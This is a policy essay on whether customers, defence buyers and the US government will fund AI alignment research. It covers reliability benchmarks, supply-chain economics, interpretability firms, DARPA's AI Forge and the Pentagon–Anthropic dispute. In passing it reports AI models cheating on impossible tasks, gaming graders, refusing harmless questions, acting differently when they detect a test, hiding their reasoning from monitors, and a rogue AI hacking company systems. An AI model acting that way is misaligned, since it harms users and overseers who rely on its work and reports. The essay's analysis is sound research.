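Buyers find it hard to compare models by how often they fail when failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A buyer who tries it on 300 tasks has about a 3% chance of seeing the problem. Even a customer who runs 30,000 tasks a year will see only about three disasters, too few to distinguish this supplier from one whose agents fail half as often. Similarly, used-car buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one offer an average price for both, so the seller of the sound car gets nothing extra for it.

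A longer trial would help with rare accidents, but not with a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

Sometimes a change that customers like makes a model less safe in a way they can't see. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a report by Amir Efrati of The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. According to Efrati's source, a new technique improved the model's performance but also made it reveal less of its reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to monitor. The report adds that this isn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself; the worry is about developers who take the technique further. Customers comparing two products would see the better performance but probably wouldn't think about monitoring.

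Other failures harm people who never bought the product. According to the same report, a rogue AI had recently hacked OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As a victim rather than a customer, Hugging Face could not punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which includes the goals of everyone it affects. Customers have good reason to pay for direct alignment, but a model that writes excellent fraudulent emails for a fraudster is also directly aligned, and the victims have no say in the purchase.

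### How consistent are the best models?

Reliability should be the easiest safety-related property to sell, because customers have to deal with unreliable models every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test from Google, measures it on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The four questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, then calculated how often a model would get sixteen answers in a row right, four for each question in a family.

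The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the sixteen-answer measure, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each solved at least one question in every family, so they were capable of the tasks.

Small error rates compound quickly. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real scores are higher than that because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

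Businesses have a strong reason to want reliable agents, because small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make an error in 18% of jobs. At 99.9% per step, that falls to 2%. The improvement would barely show on an ordinary benchmark, but a company that has to find and repair the failures would pay a good deal for it.

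Buyers can already get somewhat more consistent answers by paying for more computation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the sixteen-answer measure at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its maximum, where it used about 200 times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process). Most of the models improved less, and extra reasoning helped much less on questions about images than on questions about text and symbols.

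The exam also makes suppliers easier to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. A buyer who knew only the first figure might have thought the two nearly interchangeable. But switching suppliers doesn't always help, because different companies' models often fail the same question. In one family of question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

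The gap could exist even if customers care about consistency. The problem may be technically hard, or developers may have worked on what benchmarks measured, which was usually success on a single try. Either explanation would also fit other research, cited by Kelly and colleagues, which found that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, but nobody asked them for sixteen answers in a row. A manager who compares the model with an employee may already be satisfied.

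Paying for this kind of reliability may do little for the rest of alignment. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and counting mugs more accurately doesn't make a model more honest. The scoring also shows how customers can put pressure on developers to weaken safeguards. Only Anthropic's models refused any of the questions, and refusals lowered Opus 5.5's consistency score by 4.4 percentage points. The questions were harmless, so a customer would be right to complain, but the quickest way to satisfy that customer is to make the model refuse less often in general.

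### Which buyers ask for safety?

The closest thing to evidence from buyers is *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS researchers held dozens of confidential interviews with AI developers, investors, officials and businesses adopting AI. They concluded that companies and governments tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a developer that depends on business and government customers should face more demand for safety. Consumers often know much less about a product than its developer does, and they have less reason to care about harm to others.

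AI companies also use their own models for research and to improve their other products. CNAS warns that this internal use can be hard for outsiders to see and for governments to manage. It involves no outside customers who could complain or switch to a competitor, even though developers may give their most capable models to their own staff first.

These conclusions are plausible, but interviews are weaker evidence than contracts. A purchasing manager may sincerely say that safety matters and then choose the cheaper model. Better evidence would show how much more companies pay for a model with a lower rate of serious failures, or how many customers leave after an incident. CNAS itself leaves open how much of the market will go to cheap, "good enough" AI.

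The paper also treats customer demand as insufficient on its own. It recommends more transparency from developers, clearer legal liability, support for AI insurance, and government purchasing that rewards safety. It also recommends requiring developers to inform the government about certain severe risks, particularly those from internal use. Most of these measures would help the market work by giving buyers information or making developers bear more of the costs they cause. Someone who trusts markets to reward safety could accept most of them, but would have to concede that mandates can help.

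### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

Most people use AI through a business that has built a product on somebody else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out who in this chain pays for safety. It considers a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the fine.

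The players move in this order, each trying to maximise its own profit:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where consumers buy all of it.

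Safety training works by reducing the cost of accidents. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of training data the provider uses, k is the amount the firm adds, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The penalty for imperfect training is b, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own data does.

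At the same price, consumers in this model are as willing to buy from a careless firm as from a careful one. A safer firm sells more only because its accidents cost it less, so it can profitably produce more and accept a lower price. The model therefore leaves out customers who would pay extra for safety, which may understate the incentive to be safe. On the other hand, it assumes that accidents reliably cost the firm money, so it excludes cases where a firm avoids losses because customers never discover a failure.

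Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one agency cuts its accident costs, it takes customers from the others. That gain counts in full for the agency, but for the industry much of it is just a transfer from one member to another. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's own profit responds to a cut in its costs more strongly than the industry's profit does, by a factor of

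(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for roughly one and a half times as much safety training as would suit the industry.

Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds consumers' gains to the industry's profit. By that measure, the firms in the same example invest slightly too little in safety, and they would invest too much only if γ rose above about 0.59. Stronger competition can also reduce safety investment, because it shrinks the profits that safety would protect.

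The provider's training makes the model safer for every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees, because it negotiates with each firm separately after it has already spent the money. If it charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, it captures half the benefit. With ρ at 0.5 and the firms doing some training of their own, it then invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal.

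The provider does not always invest too little, because rivalry between the firms can also raise its investment. When the provider trains the model so thoroughly that the firms add nothing, each firm is willing to pay more for a cost advantage than the advantage is worth to the industry. Adding rival providers to the economic model lowers fees but leaves safety investment about the same. If the firms can use a free open-weight model instead, total investment generally falls, because they no longer benefit from a provider's extra training.

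### What regulation does in the model

A minimum safety standard for the firms' products changes nothing if they already meet it. A stricter one raises total safety investment and never leads the provider to do less. A minimum standard for the provider's own model doesn't reduce total investment either. As long as the firms do some training of their own, a moderate standard for the provider increases both industry profit and market welfare, because it corrects the shortfall in safety investment. This result counts against opposing mandates, since the model assumes that every player cares only about profit.

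The opponent can point to other results in the same paper. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise safety investment without reducing the companies' profits, but taxpayers fund them. Fines also raise investment, but at the companies' expense. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change investment, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees.

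Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to deter cheating. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are identical, that AI gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others, and that more safety data never makes the model less useful. The analysis covers everyday errors that decline smoothly with more training data, and it excludes catastrophic risk. Its measure of market welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers, which an appendix considers separately.

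These assumptions make the model a poor guide to deceptive or catastrophic failures. But its shortfall in investment is upstream, where developers do most alignment work, and it appears even though the model assumes that every accident costs someone in the supply chain money. The provider should have even less reason to invest when the victims are outsiders or nobody notices the failure.

### Research that rivals can use

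Published research creates a similar problem among AI developers. Suppose a new way to detect deception in models costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, so the research is worth doing. But if one company pays for it and publishes, it loses $6 million while its rivals get the method for free. It also gives up any competitive advantage from the method, because everyone's models improve at the same time.

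Secrecy would let the company keep the advantage, but four developers would go without the method, and outside researchers couldn't check it or build on it. This is a serious loss for a safety technique, since an accident at a rival company can hurt everyone. Charging for the method could spread the cost, but a scientific idea is hard to sell without revealing it, and rivals may find their own version once they know it works.

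Companies will still fund alignment research that pays for itself quickly. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI while improving its profits within three to twelve months. The short period matters because a company can recover its costs from a head start of a few months, even if rivals later copy the technique, but research that takes five years and helps everyone equally gives it no head start.

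Private firms also benefit from research that others give away. In September 2026, Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the open Olmo models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had published its training materials as well as the finished model. Most commercial developers keep such materials private.

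Goodfire's own chief scientist, Tom McGrath, has argued for public money. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that interpretability would decide which country leads in AI, but still asked it to fund research, provide computing power and set up a group to develop technical standards. They argued that outside companies hesitate to invest in interpretability because they can't count on access to the inner workings of America's closed models. Like AE Studio, they stand to benefit from the support they request, and by asking for it they concede that the market alone provides too little.

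### Is there a market for interpretability?

Investors think there could be a market for safer models. By early 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic had joined an earlier round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. These sums reflect what investors expect customers to pay in future, which may be very different from what they pay now.

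The evidence from customers is weaker. SiliconANGLE (2026) named Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up, as one of Goodfire's first customers, and reported Goodfire's claim that it had halved a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in a recent project. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, but its announcement of their collaboration discloses that the clinic has a financial interest in the technology, so the partnership is not independent confirmation.

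The partners are also working together on genomics models, hoping to learn how these models reach their conclusions so they can catch spurious correlations and discover new biology. Hospitals and drug companies may pay well for this, and some of the methods may carry over to alignment. But customers who want new biological insights are not paying for research into whether a general-purpose agent is deceiving its user.

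The best evidence of demand comes from OpenAI. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The acquisition price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation at the start of the year. Seyfferth (2026) relayed the report in German on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*.

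This is how the commercial mechanism should work. OpenAI suffered an expensive failure, learned that it couldn't explain its own model, and considered spending billions of dollars on Goodfire, whose staff might be able to. But it looked for help after the breaches, and a developer might not survive a worse failure to learn from it. Considering the purchase also didn't commit OpenAI to making it. If one laboratory did buy Goodfire, other laboratories might lose access to its tools.

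### Will business pressure solve the hard problems?

In August 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work with the AI policy group Encode, asked whether ordinary business pressure would solve the hard problems of alignment. Companies obviously want agents that follow instructions. The open question is whether the work they do to get such agents will also fix failures that customers can't see.

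The optimistic answer starts from the harm reward hacking does to AI companies themselves. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that this behavior makes models less usable and holds back further reinforcement learning. Developers therefore want to fix it even if they have no interest in catastrophic risk. They also need trustworthy agents for their own research, where a false report of success can waste weeks of work.

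The cause may also be ordinary. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* traces the problem to the environments in which developers train their models. Many of these contain no simulated user who could tell the model to stop, so it may learn never to give up. As it becomes more capable, it finds ever smaller flaws in the grader. If this is right, better environments should remove much of the bad behaviour, and developers have a strong commercial reason to build them.

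Redwood Research, one of the sceptics, still estimates about a 70% chance that the particular problems it describes will shrink greatly within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will virtually disappear. These estimates are for future models doing comparable work, on tasks about as hard for them as today's tasks are for current models.

The same post also gives the best pessimistic answer. It predicts that similar misalignment will persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts disagree and no program can grade the result. Alignment research is often this hard to check. Developers may hand much of that research to AI systems, which would have to do it well even though people can't reliably tell good work from bad. Customers who want working software put little pressure on developers to solve this problem.

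How developers make their agents more reliable therefore matters a lot. They could collect better training data for commercially important tasks that are fairly easy to verify, which might do almost nothing for the hardest alignment research. They could improve human supervision of work that is moderately hard to check, which would help with some of it. Or they could develop general methods that make a model try equally hard on every task. Redwood Research thinks these methods would probably solve most of the problem if the models weren't already scheming against their developers. But a company with a product to ship will often find it cheapest to collect better training data.

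Commercial pressure can also favour the wrong training methods. Developers keep methods that improve behaviour in products, but a model can behave well in products while still gaming its training. A quick fix that removes the visible symptoms would satisfy customers but might leave the cause in place. Even visible problems are not always fixed quickly. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's Mythos model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to, roughly the same rate as earlier models, although Anthropic was presumably trying to reduce it.

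The pessimists have the better argument about the hardest problems, mainly because the optimists' evidence concerns failures that people can detect and grade. The optimists' case would be much stronger if models trained for commercial work also became more honest on research questions that nobody had trained them to answer. Until then, public money for alignment would do the most good on work that customers cannot judge, since companies already have reason to pay for the rest.

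## Does competition with China lead the US government to fund alignment research?

If customers won't pay for alignment work they can't judge, someone else has to. Supporters of the funding claim expect the US government to pay, because rivalry with China gives officials their own reason to want AI they can control. By late 2026 this argument had persuaded the Pentagon's research agency, which had set up a new programme. But the programme was small and had barely begun, while the government was asking Congress for billions of dollars to build and field more capable systems.

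### Why commanders want predictable AI

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with failures of the Patriot air-defence missile. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The armed forces responded to such accidents by funding testing for decades. This worked reasonably well because engineers can trace a conventional program's rules and check what it will do. They can't do that with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from up to trillions of learned numbers.

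The Patriot accidents were failures of reliability, and CNAS explains why misalignment would be worse. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, more capability may only make it better at finding them. Its errors are also more likely to compound, because it keeps working towards the wrong objective and may resist correction.

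Testing may not reveal the problem either. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand edge. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the problem harder to detect. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. It behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with that awareness.

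War is a bad time to discover such a flaw, because conditions are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to make them more so. Military work also conflicts with the usual commercial practice of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model used for intelligence work has to withhold information from people without clearance, and some operations require deception or force, but only with the right authorisation. A company that sells customer-service agents doesn't need to solve this problem, so alignment that satisfies the commercial market may not be enough for the Pentagon.

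According to the argument about China, alignment becomes more valuable as models improve. Today an organisation can contain a model it doesn't trust by limiting what the model can see and do. Intelligence models work with restricted data, planning models can't give orders, and cyber agents run in sealed environments under human supervision. These limits barely reduce the models' usefulness while the models are weak. But a strong cyber agent is much more useful with access to the open internet, and a strong planning model is more useful with a connection to command systems. A country that knows how to align its models can lift the limits safely and get more use from equally capable models. CNAS expects the advantage to go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on".

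The difficulty is that a commander can also lift the limits without solving alignment. Suppose a force will field a system when

p < B / L

where p is the chance of a serious failure, L is what the failure would cost, and B is what the force would lose by waiting. Alignment research lowers p. Rivalry raises B. If waiting costs 10 units and a failure costs 1,000, the force will accept a failure risk of up to 1%. If Chinese progress raises the cost of waiting to 50, it will accept up to 5%. A system with a 3% risk, which needed more work before, is now good enough to field. So rivalry makes a safe system more valuable but also makes an unsafe one more acceptable.

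In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This judgement is defensible in some cases, and CNAS calls the urgency appropriate. CNAS executive vice president Scharre (2026) also supports the strategy's focus on speed, but writes that the department's processes for checking AI "will need to catch up".

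The Federation of American Scientists memorandum on interpretability also expects officials to have to choose between fielding powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. It cites projections from AI companies that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years, and forecasts of human-level systems as early as 2027. Most of the benefits of interpretability it describes are practical. A military model may leak secrets it has memorised, or reason from old facts after an alliance has shifted. Researchers can already edit a model's knowledge or make it forget things, but this tends to damage its performance, and a better understanding of how models store knowledge might reduce the damage. A defence buyer would value these benefits, though they have less to do with whether a model is deceiving its operators.

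*Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal on 1 December, took the case to a wider conservative readership. Rosenblatt is AE Studio's chief executive and Berg is one of its research directors. They complained that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI laboratories and "buying raw AI firepower" without investing comparably in making the systems steerable. They also wrote that private laboratories "optimize for commercial performance" and so leave critical security problems unsolved.

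### What the AI Action Plan promised

The White House accepted much of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's authors wrote that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, they added that this can make advanced AI hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake". They recommended three things:

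1. A technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to mislead a system). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
2. Priority for the same subjects in the next national plan for AI research, which the Federation of American Scientists also wanted for interpretability.
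3. Hackathons in which agencies invite outside experts to test AI systems.

The Institute for Law & AI thought all three seemed useful for the security of advanced AI. Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the section as a call for "major investment".

The plan didn't contain an investment, however, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, noticed within days. AEI's commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the steps on interpretability "modest given the potential risks" and says the DARPA partnership lacks the necessary urgency and scale. About a third of the plan's recommendations had no lead agency, the plan set no timelines, and it was unclear whether any new money would follow. AEI wanted a dedicated national effort centred on interpretability. The same commentary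 welcomes the administration's proposals to cut red tape and speed up permits, so AEI was not hostile to its general approach. Six months later, when the House Science Committee (2026) was preparing to question the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, its overarching questions still included how Congress could support the plan.

### Where the money has gone

Federal funding passes through several stages, which announcements tend not to distinguish. A president's budget or a draft bill only proposes a sum. Congress may then authorise a programme, which makes it lawful to spend money on it but usually provides none. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, and an agency then has to award it.

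The Action Plan's first recommendation has progressed furthest, becoming AI Forge, a partnership between DARPA, NSF and CAISI. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting guide for universities, covers problems that any alignment researcher would recognise. It calls for ways to trace a failure back to its cause after a long chain of actions, and for models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also calls for secure environments designed for agents that may be untrustworthy, and evaluations that a model can't game by detecting that it is being tested. DARPA uses "control" for techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent, which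 is close to what most researchers mean by alignment.

DARPA says it is funding work on these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry doesn't focus on them and they remain "underfunded and under-explored". Eight AI companies helped draw up the list of problems. DARPA's explanation strongly supports the funding claim, and it is evidence against the view that the market alone will pay for this research.

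The sums are modest. DARPA initially told universities to expect projects worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It capped the first round at $1.5 million per project for twelve months of work, including labour and overheads, plus computing and access to models. Universities were keen, and DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page reports nearly 130 responses. But in August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, the programme's own site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The organisers have since set out a second research agenda, which adds the problem of controlling AI systems that do research on their own. They promised a new schedule for 23 October.

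Each university could submit one proposal per round, and the organisers planned to select only some of them. Even if all 129 institutions had won the maximum, the programme would have awarded about $194 million, slightly less than the ceiling on one of the Pentagon's contracts with individual AI laboratories.

DARPA has also paid AE Studio to run a smaller project, AICRAFT, which set out to give each of six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks. This is a sensible way to test ideas cheaply, and it also means AE Studio now receives some of the money it lobbied for.

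CAISI's position is less secure. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act proposes $100 million for it, but passing the bill would not by itself provide the money. That sum would be a large increase. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a largely machine-written reference page, puts the initial budget of CAISI's predecessor at $10 million. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed cuts at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). It is odd to propose cutting the agency that houses a national priority, though a cut to NIST need not fall on CAISI, and Congress usually changes such proposals.

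CAISI has also been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems and for joint research on them. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". A later update to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) explains that NASA has been revising its web pages because of the order.

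Congress has done more by directing agencies than by funding research. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it required the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also required the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. These requirements could increase demand for alignment by making buyers better informed. CNAS would like agencies to use them for that purpose, but an assessment framework might just as easily measure speed and accuracy.

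The government spends far more on capability than on alignment research. The Pentagon asked for $4.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure programme, which had received nothing in the two previous years, according to the military news site Defence Blog. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. Its funding was to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican quoted in The Cipher Brief.

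For comparison, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the research teams include specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system will stay within set limits.

| Programme | What it pays for | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | University research on interpretability, control and robustness | Up to $1.5 million per project | First round open to proposals; no active projects in August 2026 |
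| CAISI | Testing of advanced models | $100 million | Proposed in a discussion draft |
| Safeguarded AI (Britain) | Research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees | £59 million | Launched, with research teams funded |
| Contracts with AI laboratories | Use of advanced models in national security | Up to $200 million each | Ceilings on individual contracts |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | The US military's own AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion | Requested for 2027 |
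| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Drones and other uncrewed systems | $55 billion, up from $225 million | Requested for 2027 |

The table slightly exaggerates the imbalance. Drones and data centres cost far more than professors, and the alignment field could not spend $55 billion sensibly. The infrastructure request also depended entirely on a special budget bill, so it was no more certain than CAISI's money. But the $100 million for CAISI would be only about 2.4% of the infrastructure request, and it had not got past a draft. If rivalry with China made officials value alignment as highly as the argument's proponents suppose, funding CAISI would be one of the cheapest ways to show it.

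### Rivalry as an argument against oversight

Rivalry also gives people a reason to resist safety measures. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why America and China are both investing so heavily. AE Studio's writers start from the same observation but call for alignment research. An opinion article in the conservative Daily Wire, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, cites the Chinese threat in arguing against America adopting Anthropic's "safety regime".

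These positions are compatible with funding alignment research. Someone can reject arms control, distrust Anthropic and still want DARPA to spend more on interpretability. AE Studio goes further, and its *Media & writing* page sums up a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article with the claim that winning the AI race and making AI safe are "the same problem". But politicians who accept the premise about China will often find it more convenient to resist oversight than to fund research, because resisting oversight costs the Treasury nothing and pleases the companies concerned, while funding research requires an appropriation and several years of patience.

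The government's own language mostly emphasizes speed and size. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the policy's official home page, says that the country is in a race it intends to win, and that whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards. By that standard, a country could lead without having the best-controlled systems. Ernst, who does not oppose military AI, told the hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate". But national security also motivated the June 2026 executive order that sought early government access to the strongest models.

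Some critics reject the premise that China won't slow down if America does. Graylin called that claim "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. If he is right, the case for skipping safety work loses its main support. The funding claim would lose some of its urgency too, although the government would still have good reason to want systems that obey their operators.

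### What did the Department of War want from Anthropic?

The best-documented disagreement over safety between a defence buyer and an AI company came in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. By late February 2026 the partnership had broken down, and officials were threatening to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and the permitted uses of AI systems dated from the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

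Anthropic wanted to limit the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon and said it would keep the same two limits. According to *AI vs. the pentagon*, a newsletter essay written at the time, the difference was that OpenAI let the Pentagon decide what counted as lawful. A State Department official wrote that the contract allowed "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026). *AI vs. the pentagon* accepts that the Pentagon might not want a private company to set the bounds of military action, but considers the supply-chain threat extreme because a government can simply cancel a contract it dislikes.

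In this case the buyer wanted fewer restrictions, which is different from wanting less alignment, because the dispute was largely about whose intentions the model should follow. If a model refuses an officer's lawful order because its developer told it to, the developer may call it aligned, but the officer won't. A department that wants complete obedience has a strong reason to pay for research on making models obey.

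Even so, the episode counts against the premise that defence buyers will demand more safety than companies would otherwise provide. CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to "divergent views about how to address model reliability and alignment challenges". The supplier wanted more caution than the buyer did, and it lost the business to a rival that offered easier terms. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) shows Meta, xAI, Google and Microsoft alongside Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with defence contracts. With so many suppliers, the department can usually find one that will accept its terms.

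There is some evidence, however, that the Pentagon wants to know what might go wrong with future AI models. The Intercept obtained contracts that required AI companies to provide "risk forecasting" about the dangers of the models they would build. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that the companies had the expertise the contracts attributed to them. Even if they do, relying on suppliers to describe the risks of their own products only partly solves the Pentagon's problem.

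A commentary in Fortune (2026) concluded that the government should value "transparency and modifiability" over convenience when it buys AI. Both would help anyone trying to check a model's alignment, but modifiability would also let the department remove a safeguard it found inconvenient.

### Conditions in defence contracts

To keep the Defense Department from asking for too little safety when it buys AI, Rosenblatt and Berg want its major AI contracts to require "military-grade" alignment research. Companies would have to devote computing power to interpretability, to shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around, to keeping a model's objectives stable over time, and to eliminating sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered.

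Because this requirement is a contract term, a company can avoid it by not bidding. It is compulsory for companies that do bid, and Rosenblatt and Berg themselves write that the contracts "should mandate" the work. It could also affect civilian products if companies sell versions of the same model to civilians and the military. It differs from a law mainly in that taxpayers cover some of the cost and developers with no defence business are exempt. Anyone who supports such terms accepts that the government may require leading developers to do safety work they wouldn't otherwise choose to do.

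The Trump administration does not object in principle to using contracts this way. Its Action Plan proposed that agencies buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems are "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". Nonnecke notes that developers would have to show this by disclosing prompts, evaluations and other documents. The government can require the same kind of disclosure about whether a model hides its reasoning or cheats on tests.

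Writing good conditions is harder than agreeing to have them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies mark down bids for models whose inner workings are poorly understood, but it admits that nobody can yet reliably rank models by interpretability. A requirement to devote computing power to alignment is easier to audit, but a company could meet it by relabelling work it was already doing.

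A badly chosen test could make models more dangerous. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If the Pentagon rejects any model whose reasoning looks suspicious, developers have an incentive to train the reasoning to look harmless, and CNAS warns that this may hide the misalignment without removing it. CNAS would rather have agencies assume that a model is working against them and have testers take its place, with the same access to emails and code, and try to do harm without getting caught. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check the other's. Finally, it recommends supporting cryptographic methods that let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

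### Is China competing on alignment?

Rosenblatt and Berg write that the Chinese government understands that alignment research makes AI more capable, and that American policymakers do not. As evidence, they say that Chinese policy since 2017 has called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", that Chinese strategists want systems to remain under command, and that the government launched an $8.2 billion AI investment fund in January 2025.

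The fund is industrial, so it is better evidence of competition over capability. The slogan is more relevant, but a government can want controllable AI for many reasons, including political ones, without believing that control will make it more powerful. American officials also say they want AI to be secure and reliable, but judging by their budgets, such statements may have little practical effect.

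China is doing some AI safety work of its own. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, report that Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework in September 2025. In it, the authorities warn that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, and that systems might replicate themselves beyond human control. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, had tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk. Knight and Singer add that talk about these risks is still more common in China than concrete policy.

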